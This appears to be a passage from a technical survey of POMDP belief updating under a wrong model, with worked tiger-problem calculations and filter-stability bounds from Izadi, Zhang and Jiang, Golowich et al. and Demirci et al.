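If the reward depends only on s and a, the agent can update on it by first reweighting its old belief by P(r|s,a) and then running the ordinary update. The reward is evidence about the previous state, and the ordinary update uses T to turn the reweighted belief into a belief about the current state. In the coffee example, with no inspection, a penalty raises the belief about the previous state from 0.5 to 1, and applying T then gives 0.9 for the current state.

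Updating a belief from an observed reward requires the full reward distribution, not just its mean R(s,a). Suppose one state always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both have a mean of 1, so the difference doesn't matter to an agent that maximizes only the expected next reward, but a single reward of 10 identifies the second state.

Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proposed this update and tested it on standard problems. Izadi (2007), in *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describes the method and results in detail. By default, Izadi gives probability 1 to the reward listed in the model and 0 to every other, but notes that a modeller who knows the full distribution can use it instead. The default suits test problems whose rewards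 are fixed numbers. If rewards were noisy, almost every observed reward would have probability zero in every state, and the update would be undefined.

Izadi used five test problems, choosing three of them (a network-management problem, a version of the coffee problem and a small corridor with two goals) because their rewards contain information that the observations lack. In the other two, a 4×4 grid and a space shuttle problem, rewards add little or no information. She first ran the same random policy for 100 steps, updating the belief with and without rewards, and measured the belief's entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain of the state. Using rewards lowered the entropy in the first three problems and made no noticeable difference in the other two.

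The planning results are more mixed. On the coffee problem, an exact algorithm failed to solve the standard model in five hours but very quickly solved the version that also uses rewards to update beliefs. With ten steps to go, the value function had 263 linear pieces under the standard update and 5 with rewards. On the network problem, the value of a uniform starting belief rose from 293 to 340, but planning took about 27% longer because each combination of reward and observation counts as a separate observation. On the grid, the value stayed at 1.209 and planning took about 16% longer.

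Two of the results look wrong. Over ten steps, the shuttle problem's value falls from 11.97 to 11.24 when the agent also uses its rewards as evidence. Extra evidence can't lower the best achievable value, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. With an approximate planner, the average reward on the two-goal corridor drops from 1.24 to 0.48, although exact planning gave both versions the same value. The safest conclusion is that rewards help where one would expect them to, sometimes by a lot. Since Izadi picked three problems for their informative rewards, one can't tell from the experiments how common such problems are.

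But when the agent updates its beliefs using rewards, a mistake in the reward distribution corrupts those beliefs as well as its choices. A policy that relies on seeing rewards is also useless on a robot that stops receiving them when it leaves the laboratory.

### Expected reward under a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues state that the belief MDP's reward, ρ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s,a), is the true expected reward if T and O are correct. The prior must also be correct because it is the first belief.

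Without the condition, write b*(s) for the probability of s given the history under the true model. The true expected reward of action a is Σₛ b*(s) R(s,a), so the agent's forecast is off by

Σₛ [b(s) − b*(s)] R(s,a)

This can be zero by luck, for instance if the agent confuses only states with the same reward. In general, its size is at most ½ Σₛ |b(s) − b*(s)| times the difference between the highest and lowest values of R(s,a) for that action. The sum in this bound is the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which ranges from 0 (identical beliefs) to 2 (no state has positive probability under both). Many authors include the ½ in the definition, which makes the maximum 1.

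Suppose the coffee robot's inspection is jammed and always returns "no", and that the user doesn't change her mind. After three inspections, the robot's belief that she wants coffee has fallen from 0.5 to 0.015. If the penalty for idling when she wants coffee is 1, the robot expects an average penalty of 0.015 per step from idling, while the true expected penalty is still 0.5. The robot did not inspect in order to lower its forecast, because under its own model an inspection is as likely to bring bad news as good. But the real sensor returns only "no", and each reading makes the forecast more optimistic. If the robot could observe its penalties, their average would soon reveal the error.

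### Models that no data can separate

So far, "the true model" has meant one particular set of states with one T and one O. Data can't always single it out. In the simplest case, a modeller splits one of the true states into two identical copies. Every prediction stays the same, but the belief now divides that state's probability between the copies.

Whether randomness is represented in the transition distribution T or in the prior is partly the modeller's choice. According to *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018), any POMDP is equivalent, over any finite number of turns, to a deterministic one whose only uncertainty is about the initial state. Consider a robot whose moves fail 10% of the time. Suppose instead that the failures were decided at random before the robot started, and that the state includes a list of which moves will fail. T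 then contains only zeros and ones, and the prior gives each list its probability. The robot could not tell from any sequence of actions and observations whether the failures had been decided in advance.

Zhang and Jiang show that this ambiguity can also make learning much harder. They study off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Methods for this usually assume that the analyst knows the number of hidden states. Zhang and Jiang object that the hidden state space is "an ungrounded object", so it is hard to see where the analyst would get that number.

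Their counterexample has H steps and two actions, L and R (the letter R stands for an action here, not the reward). Nothing the agent sees before the last step depends on what it does. There are three models:

| Model | Hidden states before the last step | When the agent gets a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | One per step | If its last action is L |
| M₁ | Every possible list of past actions | If its last action is L |
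| M₂ | Every possible list of past actions | If its last action is L, or if all its actions are R |

M₁ generates the same observations as the true process under every policy. Its belief always puts probability 1 on one list of past actions, but the world has no states corresponding to these lists. No amount of data could rule out M₁, and an analyst who only wants to predict observations and rewards would have no reason to reject it, because its predictions are always correct.

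She has trouble when choosing between M₁ and M₂. Suppose the data come from an agent that acts at random, and she wants to evaluate the policy that always plays R. The truth and M₁ give this policy a value of 0, and M₂ gives it a value of 1. But M₁ and M₂ assign the same likelihood to every run except those in which the agent played R every time. With 20 actions, that is about one run in a million, and each further action halves the chance. Zhang and Jiang prove that a manageable amount of data is enough if the true model itself is among the candidates and each observation carries enough information about the state. The guarantee no longer holds if the true model is replaced with an observably equivalent one.

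The fix requires every candidate model to be "revealing", meaning that future observations carry enough information to distinguish its hidden states. M₁ and M₂ are far from revealing, because thousands of their states have identical futures. If every candidate is revealing, and the agent that collected the data chose its actions from the current observation alone, the guarantee holds again, with an extra error term that depends on how closely the best candidate matches the observable process. The true model doesn't have to be revealing or have the same number of states as the candidates.

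Zhang and Jiang's rewards depend only on observations, so two models that predict the same observations also agree on the value of every policy. But a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has a disease is asking about the hidden state itself. If two models fit every possible test result equally well but disagree about the disease, more tests of the same kind won't help her choose between them.

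### Predictions in place of hidden states

One reply is to stop modelling hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed representing an agent's situation by predictions of what it would observe if it took certain actions. They suggested that these representations may be easier to learn than POMDP states and depend less on an accurate prior model, because they are grounded in data.

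A predictive state representation (PSR) is built from tests. A test q is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left". Its prediction p(q|h) is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions after history h. Each test has some probability uq(s) of succeeding from each hidden state, so p(q|h) = Σₛ b(s) uq(s). Baisero and Amato explain that a limited set of core tests is enough, because the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for the core tests. There are never more core tests than hidden states. After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new prediction for each core test is

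p(q|hao) = p(aoq|h) / p(ao|h)

where aoq is the test that starts with a and o and continues with q. This is still Bayes' rule, but every quantity in it is a probability of something the agent could observe.

In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard the tiger once on the left believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. It therefore predicts with probability 0.745 that it will hear the tiger on the left again the next time it listens. An experimenter can check this prediction by counting how often two reports agree, but has to look behind the doors to check the belief.

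PSRs remove the ambiguity between the truth and M₁ in Zhang and Jiang's example, since models that predict the same observations have the same PSR. They can also be much smaller. Izadi describes a navigation problem with 576 combinations of position and heading, where an agent could distinguish only 288 whatever actions it took. But M₁ and M₂ make different predictions, so they have different PSRs, and telling them apart takes as much data as before. The numbers in a PSR can also be wrong, just like those in T and O.

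The more awkward problem is that a PSR merges states that no test can tell apart, even when their rewards differ. Baisero and Amato illustrate this with a five-cell corridor, in which an agent picks up a load at one end and drops it off at the other. The agent can observe whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The corridor has ten states but only five core tests, because the load never affects what the agent observes. The load does affect the reward, which the agent gets for loading only when empty and for unloading only when loaded.

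An agent with an ordinary belief can handle this task because it can work out from its history whether it has a load. The PSR can't represent the reward, and the closest linear approximation gives 0.5 at either end, whether or not the agent has a load. The best policy under that approximation is to walk to one end and stay there. On the real task, that policy averages 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for choosing actions at random.

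Baisero and Amato found the same defect in 8 of the 63 problems they examined, most of them from a standard collection. They could solve six of the eight. In five of those, the approximate rewards led to a worse policy, and in the sixth, every policy scored the same, including the random one. Izadi avoids the defect by counting the reward as part of the observation, but then the agent has to see its rewards while it acts. Baisero and Amato add predictions of the average reward that would follow each test. This extended representation reproduced the rewards of all 63 problems exactly, and its policies performed as well as those based on beliefs. It still needs no more predictions than the POMDP has states, but someone has to supply or measure the rewards when building it.

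## A worked calculation: the tiger problem with a wrong model

The tiger problem is small enough that we can put one wrong number into the agent's model and calculate exactly how much expected reward the agent loses. Unless stated otherwise, the true problem has the usual values. Listening gives a reward of −1 and is correct with probability 0.85, opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100.

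### Adding up errors in log-odds

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If the agent believes with probability b that the tiger is on the left, the log-odds are ln(b/(1−b)), which is 0 for an even belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, so in log-odds each update is an addition. The tiger counter raises and lowers a variable in response to measurements, and Thrun et al. (2005) point out in *Probabilistic robotics* that any algorithm that does this can be interpreted as a Bayes filter in log-odds form.

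Write c for the true accuracy of listening, c′ for the accuracy the agent assumes, and d for the lead, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds. The agent's log-odds are its prior log-odds plus d × ln(c′/(1−c′)). Subtracting the correct log-odds gives the error:

error = (assumed prior log-odds − true prior log-odds) + d × [ln(c′/(1−c′)) − ln(c/(1−c))]

The first term is the error from a wrong prior, which stays the same however long the agent listens, while the error from a wrong O is the second term and changes with every sound. A sound shifts the log-odds by 1.735 at an accuracy of 0.85 and by 0.619 at 0.65, so an agent that assumes 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.65 adds 1.116 too much for each unit of lead. At a true accuracy of 0.65, the lead moves towards the tiger's side by 0.3 per listen on average, so the error grows by an average of about 0.33 per listen.

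This agent would still correctly identify which side the tiger is on if it listened for long enough. But its confidence is wrong, and it uses that confidence to decide when to stop listening.

### A wrong prior

Suppose the agent starts 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, when both sides are equally likely. Its initial log odds are off by ln 9, or about 2.2, which is roughly how far one and a quarter sounds would shift them.

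With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal policy opens a door once the probability that the tiger is behind it falls below about 0.04. The agent therefore opens the right-hand door as soon as it has heard one more sound from the left than from the right, but doesn't open the left-hand door until it has heard four more from the right than from the left. In the first round, it picks the tiger's door 8.9% of the time and earns an average reward of −2.7, compared with 3.0% and 4.0 for an agent with the correct prior.

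The wrong prior affects the agent only until it first opens a door. Opening a door resets the tiger to a random door, and the agent's T includes this, so its belief returns to the correct value of 0.5. The wrong prior therefore reduces the agent's total reward by about 6.7, however many rounds it plays.

### Hearing that is worse than the agent assumes

A wrong O does damage in every round. Suppose the agent assumes its observations have an accuracy of 0.85, and so opens a door at a lead of two, but their true accuracy is 0.65.

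The lead goes up or down by one with each sound until it reaches a limit on either side. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet £1 at a time until one has no money left. *Gambler's ruin*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Leeds, gives formulas for the probability of ruin and the expected length of the game. *Gambler’s ruin* covers any starting point, which the lopsided limits of the wrong-prior case require. If the agent starts from an even belief and opens at a lead of k, the formulas simplify. With x = (1−c)/c,

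probability of opening the tiger's door: w = xᵏ/(1 + xᵏ)

expected number of listens: n = k(1 − xᵏ)/[(2c − 1)(1 + xᵏ)]

On average, a round earns 10 − 110w − n and takes n + 1 steps. All rounds are alike, so the long-run reward per step is (10 − 110w − n)/(n + 1).

For the overconfident agent, x = 0.35/0.65 = 0.538 and x² = 0.290. Then w = 0.290/1.290 = 0.225 and n = 2 × 0.710/(0.3 × 1.290) = 3.67. The average reward per round is 10 − 24.7 − 3.7 = −18.4, and a round takes 4.67 steps on average, which gives −3.9 per step. When the agent opens a door, it assigns probability 0.970 to having picked the safe one, but the true probability is 0.775.

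The table compares this agent with three others. Kaelbling and colleagues give a lead of five as the rule for an accuracy of 0.65.

| True accuracy | Assumed accuracy | Opens at a lead of | Opens the tiger's door | Listens per round | Reward per round | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.02% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 5 | 4.3% | 15.2 | −10.0 | −0.62 |
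| 0.65 | 0.85 | 2 | 22.5% | 3.7 | −18.4 | −3.94 |

Poor hearing is expensive even for an agent that knows about it. Going from an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.65 lowers the reward from 1.08 to −0.62 per step with a correct model. The wrong model then takes off another 3.3. (An agent that earns −0.62 per step is still better off than one that listens forever, which earns −1.)

Studies that re-solve the problem for each noise level measure only the first of these two losses. For example, *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025) trains a separate policy, with the correct rate in its model, for each of four false-positive rates from 0% to 30%, and finds that costs rise with the rate.

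The overconfident agent's observations contain evidence that its model is wrong. Starting from an even belief, two sounds in a row should agree 74.5% of the time under its model, but they agree only 54.5% of the time. A few hundred pairs would be enough to show that the model is wrong, but the agent's counter doesn't record them.

### Why overconfidence costs more here

The opposite mistake reduces reward much less. An agent that assumes a listening accuracy of 0.65 when the true accuracy is 0.85 waits for a lead of five and earns 0.35 per step instead of 1.08, a loss of 0.73.

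Per round, the overconfident agent listens 11.6 fewer times than an agent that knows its true accuracy, which raises its reward by 11.6. But it opens the tiger's door 18 percentage points more often, which lowers its reward by 20.0, so it ends up 8.4 worse off. Its rounds are also less than a third as long, so it takes these losses more than three times as often. The underconfident agent loses 4.5 per round by listening 4.5 more times and gains back 3.3 by almost never opening the tiger's door. It is only about 1.2 worse off per round, and the rest of its loss comes from playing fewer rounds.

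The two errors also have different worst cases. An agent that assumes its hearing is useless never has a reason to open a door, so it listens forever and earns −1 per step. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) produced this failure in a language-model agent whose belief comes from a separate Bayesian program. With the observation step switched off, the belief stayed at 0.5, and the agent was still listening at the time limit in 23 of 25 runs. An agent that assumes its hearing is 85% accurate when it is useless listens four times per round on average, then has a 50% chance of opening the tiger's door. It earns an average of −49 per round, or −9.8 per step.

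Underconfidence is the safer error in the table because the tiger's penalty is ten times the size of the prize. With a penalty of 30 instead of 100, the leads that give the highest reward per step are two at an accuracy of 0.85 and three at 0.65. The overconfident agent then loses 0.24 per step compared with a correct model, while the underconfident agent loses 0.60.

The figures also mix two criteria, because the leads of two and five come from discounted problems while the rewards per step are undiscounted. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest that many POMDPs should probably use average reward, and describe discounting as a convenient approximation when a task goes on indefinitely. At an accuracy of 0.85, a lead of two is best with or without discounting. At 0.65, a lead of five is best with a discount factor of 0.75, but six is slightly better with a discount factor of 0.95 or no discounting.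 A lead of six would change −0.62 in the table to −0.58, and 0.35 to 0.15, but overconfidence would still reduce the reward far more than underconfidence.

### A tiger that moves

In the standard problem, the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged until the agent opens a door. When *Belief-State Engine* dropped that step, the agent's results hardly changed. To see what a wrong T does, we have to let the tiger move.

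Suppose that each time the agent listens, the tiger first switches sides with probability 0.05 and then makes a sound, which the agent hears correctly with probability 0.85. The agent assumes that the tiger never moves. It only listens, and it hears ten sounds from the left and then ten from the right. The table gives the probability that the tiger is on the left.

| Sounds so far | Agent that assumes a still tiger | Correct belief |
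|---|---|---|
| 10 left | 0.99999997 | 0.989 |
| 10 left, 1 right | 0.9999998 | 0.734 |
| 10 left, 2 right | 0.999999 | 0.303 |
| 10 left, 5 right | 0.9998 | 0.013 |
| 10 left, 10 right | 0.5 | 0.011 |

The agent needs ten contrary sounds to return to even odds, because it gives old and new sounds equal weight. The correct belief falls below one half after two contrary sounds.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the correct log-odds update for a hidden state that can switch at each step. If the switching probability is H, the predicted log-odds before the next observation always stay between −ln((1−H)/H) and ln((1−H)/H). With H = 0.05, the upper limit is ln 19, or 2.94, which is a probability of 0.95, because there is a 5% chance that the tiger has just moved, however many left sounds the agent has heard. The next left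 sound adds 1.735 to the log-odds, so the updated probability cannot exceed about 0.991.

The exact level follows from requiring that one more left sound leaves the belief b unchanged. The prediction is 0.05 + 0.9b, and applying Bayes' rule to it gives

b = (0.0425 + 0.765b)/(0.185 + 0.63b)

The solution is b = 0.989. From there, one right sound gives 0.734 and a second gives 0.303.

The correct belief adjusts quickly when the tiger moves, but it is also easily disturbed by error, and a single false sound takes it from 0.989 to 0.734. The right balance between responding to moves and ignoring false sounds depends on H, which an agent must either be given or estimate. Glaze and colleagues tested people on a task in which stars appeared on a screen from a source that switched at a rate they weren't told. The switching rates that best explained people's choices correlated with the true rates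 (r = 0.72), but people adapted imperfectly.

For an agent that opens doors, though, this wrong T does little harm. If it opens a door at a lead of two, it listens 2.8 times per round, picks the tiger's door 3.9% of the time, and earns a reward of 0.79 per step. That is less than 1.08, but almost entirely because the problem is harder. An agent with the correct T would act the same except after several alternating sounds, when a lead of two is weaker evidence than the count implies. The wrong T does little harm because its error builds up over time, and this agent discards its evidence every three or four steps, when it opens a door.

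### A wrong penalty

Now let the prior, T and O be correct, but suppose the agent believes that the tiger's door costs 20 instead of 100.

After one sound, the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being behind the door the sound came from, which is correct. Under its model, the expected reward for opening the other door is 10 × 0.85 − 20 × 0.15 = 5.5. Subtracting 1 for the listen leaves 4.5 per two-step round, or 2.25 per step. Waiting until one side leads by two sounds would give only 1.74 per step, so the agent opens after one sound. The true penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100, so the true expected reward for opening is 10 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = −6.5. Each round therefore averages −7.5, or −3.75 per step.

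That is nearly as bad as the overconfident agent's −3.94, and both agents open doors too soon. But checking their beliefs against the tiger's actual position would reveal a fault only in the overconfident agent, which is right 77.5% of the time when it assigns a probability of 97%. The agent with the wrong penalty assigns 85% and is right 85% of the time. No test of its beliefs can reveal its error, but comparing the first penalty of 100 it receives with the penalty in its model would.

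Many errors in R cost nothing at all. Cassandra and colleagues found that the optimal agent listens less when the tiger is less dangerous, and the formulas give the points at which the rule changes, if the agent maximises reward per step:

| Penalty the agent assumes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Below about 3 | Opens a door without listening |
| About 3 to 28 | Opens after one sound |
| About 28 to 114 | Waits for a lead of two |
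| About 114 to 500 | Waits for a lead of three |

An agent that assumes a penalty of 30 therefore acts optimally, even though its figure is wrong by a factor of more than three. One that assumes 20 loses 4.8 per step. One that assumes 200 waits for a lead of three and earns 0.98 per step, 0.1 less than the best. How much reward the agent loses depends on whether the error in R takes it across one of these boundaries, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the loss.

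### How far these numbers carry

An exact calculation can give the probability of events too rare to estimate from a small simulation. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* simulated a tiger policy 100 times at a false-positive rate of 15%. The policy waited for a lead of three before opening a door, and the agent opened the wrong door once. The formula gives the chance of this error as 0.55%, or one in 183.

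The calculation can also show how much error a rule tolerates. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) poses the general problem of finding the largest change in O that still guarantees a fixed policy a value above some threshold. For a lead of two in the tiger problem, we can solve this by hand if the accuracy is the same on both sides and doesn't change over time. The reward per step falls to zero at an accuracy of 0.793. At 0.75, the agent opens the tiger's door 10% of the time, so opening a door is worth −1, the same as listening. Below that, the agent would do better never to open a door. A designer who measured an accuracy of 0.85 has a margin of about six percentage points before the reward per step becomes negative.

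These margins are specific to this problem and its payoffs. The penalty of 30 reversed the asymmetry between overconfidence and underconfidence, so a toy problem can refute a general rule about which errors are worse but can't establish one. Real errors are also more complicated than one wrong constant. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* mentions cameras that drift out of calibration and damaged temperature sensors, whose accuracy changes while the system is running.

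Changing one number at a time also hides how errors combine. Suppose an agent assumes an accuracy of 0.85 when the truth is 0.65, and a penalty of 3,000 when the truth is 100. Its beliefs are badly overconfident, but the exaggerated penalty makes it wait for a lead of five. It therefore behaves the same as the agent that Kaelbling and colleagues describe for an accuracy of 0.65, and earns the same −0.62 per step. Correcting only the penalty would lower its reward to −3.94 per step.

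## Theorems on how model error spreads to beliefs and decisions

The tiger calculations cover one small problem. Theorems can cover whole classes of problems, but they give only an upper limit on the damage. Many of them come down to one inequality. Let eₜ be the expected distance between the agent's belief and the correct belief after t steps. Then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ K eₜ + ε

Here ε is the most error that one update with the wrong T and O can add, and K is the largest factor by which an update can multiply the existing error. If K is below 1, each update shrinks the earlier error, and the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − K). With K = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, that bound is 0.1. If K is 1 or more, the bound on eₜ keeps growing. Once it passes 2, the largest possible total variation distance between two beliefs, it no longer constrains the error.

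A wrong prior is the special case ε = 0. The error enters once, and the only question is whether it goes away.

### Forgetting a wrong prior

Filter stability means that a filter started from a wrong prior converges to the correct belief. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, describe two ways this can happen. The state may change so randomly that its starting point stops mattering, or the observations may reveal the state. Their theorem relies on the first of these.

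The Dobrushin coefficient δ measures the randomness of a table of probabilities as the smallest overlap between any two of its rows. The overlap of two rows is the sum of the smaller entry in each column. For example, the rows (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have a coefficient of 1/3, which is the overlap of the first two. In the table for T, each row gives the distribution of the next state from one current state. The coefficient of this table is 1 when the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 when some two current states have no possible next state in common.

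The prediction step multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − δ(T), but updating on an observation can increase it. In one of McDonald and Yüksel's examples, the correct belief is (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and the wrong one is (0.20, 0.65, 0.15), so the distance between them is 0.30. After one observation, the expected distance is 0.37. Most of the increase comes from an observation that rules out the third state. After that observation, the probability of the first state is 0.19 under the correct belief and 0.48 under the wrong one.

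On average, an observation multiplies the distance by at most 2 − δ(O). For a wrong prior, this gives

K = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(O))

If the agent has several actions, δ(T) is the lowest value across those actions. When K is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially under every policy. If δ(T) is above 1/2, this holds for any sensor.

Oddly, the condition favours uninformative sensors, as McDonald and Yüksel acknowledge. A sensor that reveals the state exactly would correct any prior at the first reading, but it gets the worst factor, 2, because its rows don't overlap. This happens because the proof uses an inequality that doesn't account for what the observation reveals.

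Listening for a tiger that stays put fails the condition. The two rows of T don't overlap at all, so δ(T) = 0. The rows of O are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), which overlap by 0.3, so K = 1.7. But failing a sufficient condition does not prove that the filter is unstable. Suppose the agent starts from an even belief when the tiger is actually on the left 90% of the time:

| Listens | Expected distance from the correct belief | Limit with K = 1.7 |
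|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 161 |

The filter forgets its prior quickly, although the theorem does not prove this. The error in log-odds never changes, but as both beliefs approach certainty, the same gap in log-odds becomes a tiny gap in probability. If the agent's hearing were useless, K would be 1, which is closer to meeting the condition, but the filter would be unstable because the belief would never move from the prior.

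### Informative observations and short windows

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, place a condition on the observations instead of on T. They object that a condition on T has to hold for every action the agent might take. An engineer can often add better sensors, but usually can't change how the state changes over time.

They assume that different beliefs predict noticeably different observations. For any two beliefs, the distance between the predicted distributions of observations must be at least g times the distance between the beliefs, for some fixed g above 0. When the agent listens for the tiger, g is 0.7, whether or not the tiger moves.

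The proof uses another measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prediction step can't increase the divergence of the agent's belief from the correct one. An observation reduces it on average, by the divergence between the agent's forecast of that observation and the correct forecast. In the example above, the divergence between the beliefs starts at 0.368. The agent forecasts a sound from the left with probability 0.5, but the correct probability is 0.78, and the divergence between those forecasts is 0.166. The expected divergence after one listen is 0.368 − 0.166 = 0.202. The expected divergence keeps falling as long as different beliefs imply different forecasts.

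Turning this into an exponential rate takes more work. In the informal version of their theorem, the expected distance between the correct belief and one that started out uniform t steps ago is at most

|S| (1 − g⁴)ᵗ

With g = 0.7, the limit falls by 24% per listen. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result with an unspecified constant in the number of steps, so the formula gives the rate more reliably than the exact number of observations needed.

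An agent can therefore keep only a window of its last few actions and observations and use them to update a uniform belief. The result is close on average to the belief based on the full history, and the window only has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the accuracy required. A planner can work with these short histories instead of all possible beliefs. Earlier work, such as *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020), also linked finite windows to filter stability, and *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) applies the Dobrushin condition to continuous states.

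Many familiar problems violate the assumption of Golowich and colleagues, which requires at least as many possible observations as states. The four-cell corridor has only two observations, and so does Spaan's robot, which has 26 positions. The assumption can also fail when every state has different observation probabilities, because two mixtures of states can still have the same ones. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can remain hard in that case.

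Their theorem also assumes that T and O are correct. But a short window can help an agent whose T is wrong, because it makes the agent discard old observations. If the tiger switches sides with probability 0.05 before each sound, and the agent hears ten sounds from the left and then three from the right, the correct probability of "left" is 0.08. An agent that assumes the tiger never moves gives 0.999995 if it counts all thirteen sounds, and 0.15 if it uses only the last five. If the tiger did stay put, the short window would discard useful evidence.

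### When T and O are wrong

The first thing to work out is how much error a wrong T or O can add in one update. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, a paper they later revised, compare how the belief MDPs of the two models distribute probability over the next belief. Write T̂ and Ô for the assumed distributions. The distance between the two belief-transition distributions is then at most

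2 [d_TV(T, T̂) + d_TV(O, Ô)]

where d_TV is the largest total variation distance between corresponding rows. This requires no assumptions about either model. The proof adds up two effects of a wrong model: the agent expects the wrong mix of observations, and it computes the wrong belief from each one.

The distance on the left is the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which treats beliefs with similar probabilities as close. It is the most that the expected value of a function of the next belief can differ between the models, if the function's largest absolute value and its maximum steepness add up to at most 1.

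Demirci and colleagues test the bound on a two-state example equivalent to listening for a tiger that doesn't move. From an even belief, an accuracy of 0.85 leads to a belief of 0.85 or 0.15, each with probability one half. An assumed accuracy of 0.65 leads to 0.65 or 0.35. The two models' rows of O are 0.4 apart, so the bound is 0.8, while the actual distance at the even belief is 0.125. If the accuracies differ by x, the bound is 4x and the actual distance is 2x/(3 + x). The bound is at least six times the actual distance here, but both shrink in proportion to x, so no theorem could show that belief error always shrinks faster than model error.

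To follow the error over many updates, we again need K. Demirci and colleagues give a sufficient condition for errors to contract:

(1 − δ(T))(3 − 2δ(O)) < 1

This condition is stricter than the one for a wrong prior because it also accounts for different beliefs predicting different observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also adds a term for model error. In its four-state example, the factor is 0.88, compared with 0.49 for a wrong prior alone.

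For listening with a still tiger, the left-hand side is 1 × (3 − 0.6) = 2.4, so there is no guarantee. Suppose instead that the tiger switches sides with probability q before each sound. For q up to one half, the rows of T overlap by 2q and the condition becomes 2.4(1 − 2q) < 1, which holds only when q is above about 0.29. The condition fails again when q is above about 0.71, because a tiger that nearly always switches is as predictable as one that nearly always stays. The wrong-prior condition requires q above about 0.21.

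Suppose q is 0.4, so K = 0.48. The agent knows q but assumes an accuracy of 0.80 when the true accuracy is 0.85. Corresponding rows of the true and assumed O are therefore 0.1 apart, and by Demirci and colleagues' bounds, one update adds at most 0.15 to the error in the probability that the tiger is on the left. The long-run average error is then at most 0.15/0.52, or about 0.29. Running the two filters side by side gives an error of about 0.05.

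### What a wrong model costs

The simplest bound on lost reward does not require the filter to forget anything. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, consider a controller that knows O and the prior but designs its policy for the wrong T. Under any fixed policy, the two models' distributions over histories differ by at most t × d_TV(T, T̂) after t steps. Weighting by the discount factor and adding up gives

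loss ≤ 2 Rmax γ/(1 − γ)² × d_TV(T, T̂)

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward. Discounting limits how long an error matters, even if the belief never recovers from it.

When the agent assumes that the tiger stays still but it moves with probability 0.05, the distance between the models is 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision, so we can centre the rewards and use Rmax = 55. With γ = 0.75, the loss is at most 2 × 55 × 12 × 0.1 = 132. This is tighter than the trivial bound of 440, which is the most any policy could lose in total.

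Demirci and colleagues separate two situations that are easy to confuse. In policy transfer, the controller knows the true model and computes correct beliefs, but applies a policy optimised for an approximate one. A designer might do this because the true model is too complicated to solve. In misspecification, the controller has only the wrong model and uses it both to choose the policy and to update the belief. With a correct prior, the losses are bounded by

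policy transfer: 2γLΔ/(1 − γ)²

misspecification: 2γLΔ/(1 − γ)² + [2L/(1 − γK)] [ε₀ + γε/(1 − γ)]

Here Δ is the distance between the two belief-transition distributions, ε is the error added by one update, and ε₀ is the error added by a first observation before any action. L limits how quickly the optimal value can change with the belief. It equals k/(1 − γK), where k is the steepest change in reward between states. (For these bounds, Demirci and colleagues measure distances between beliefs by how far probability has to move. With the two tiger positions one unit apart, that is the difference in probability, and k is 110.)

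The bounds require γK to be below 1. When the tiger stays still, K = 2.4, so they apply only if γ is below 0.42. An error of at most r in the expected rewards adds 2r/(1 − γ)² to either bound and does not change the belief terms.

The tiger that moves with probability 0.4 provides a numerical example. In this example, the agent hears a sound after every action, with a true accuracy of 0.85 and an assumed accuracy of 0.80, and γ is 0.75. Demirci and colleagues also give a sharper bound for cases where the assumed model meets the contraction requirement too, as it does here.

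| | Policy transfer | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| General bound on the loss | 619 | 914 |
| Sharper bound | 151 | 438 |
| Largest loss any policy could have | 440 | 440 |
| Actual loss | 0 | 0 |

The actual loss is zero because this tiger moves too often for the agent to find it. The correct belief never rises above 0.89, so opening a door has an expected reward of at most −2.6, while listening has a reward of −1. Under either model, the best policy is to listen forever. The general bounds are higher than any possible loss, and even the sharper one rules out almost none of the possible losses in the misspecified case.

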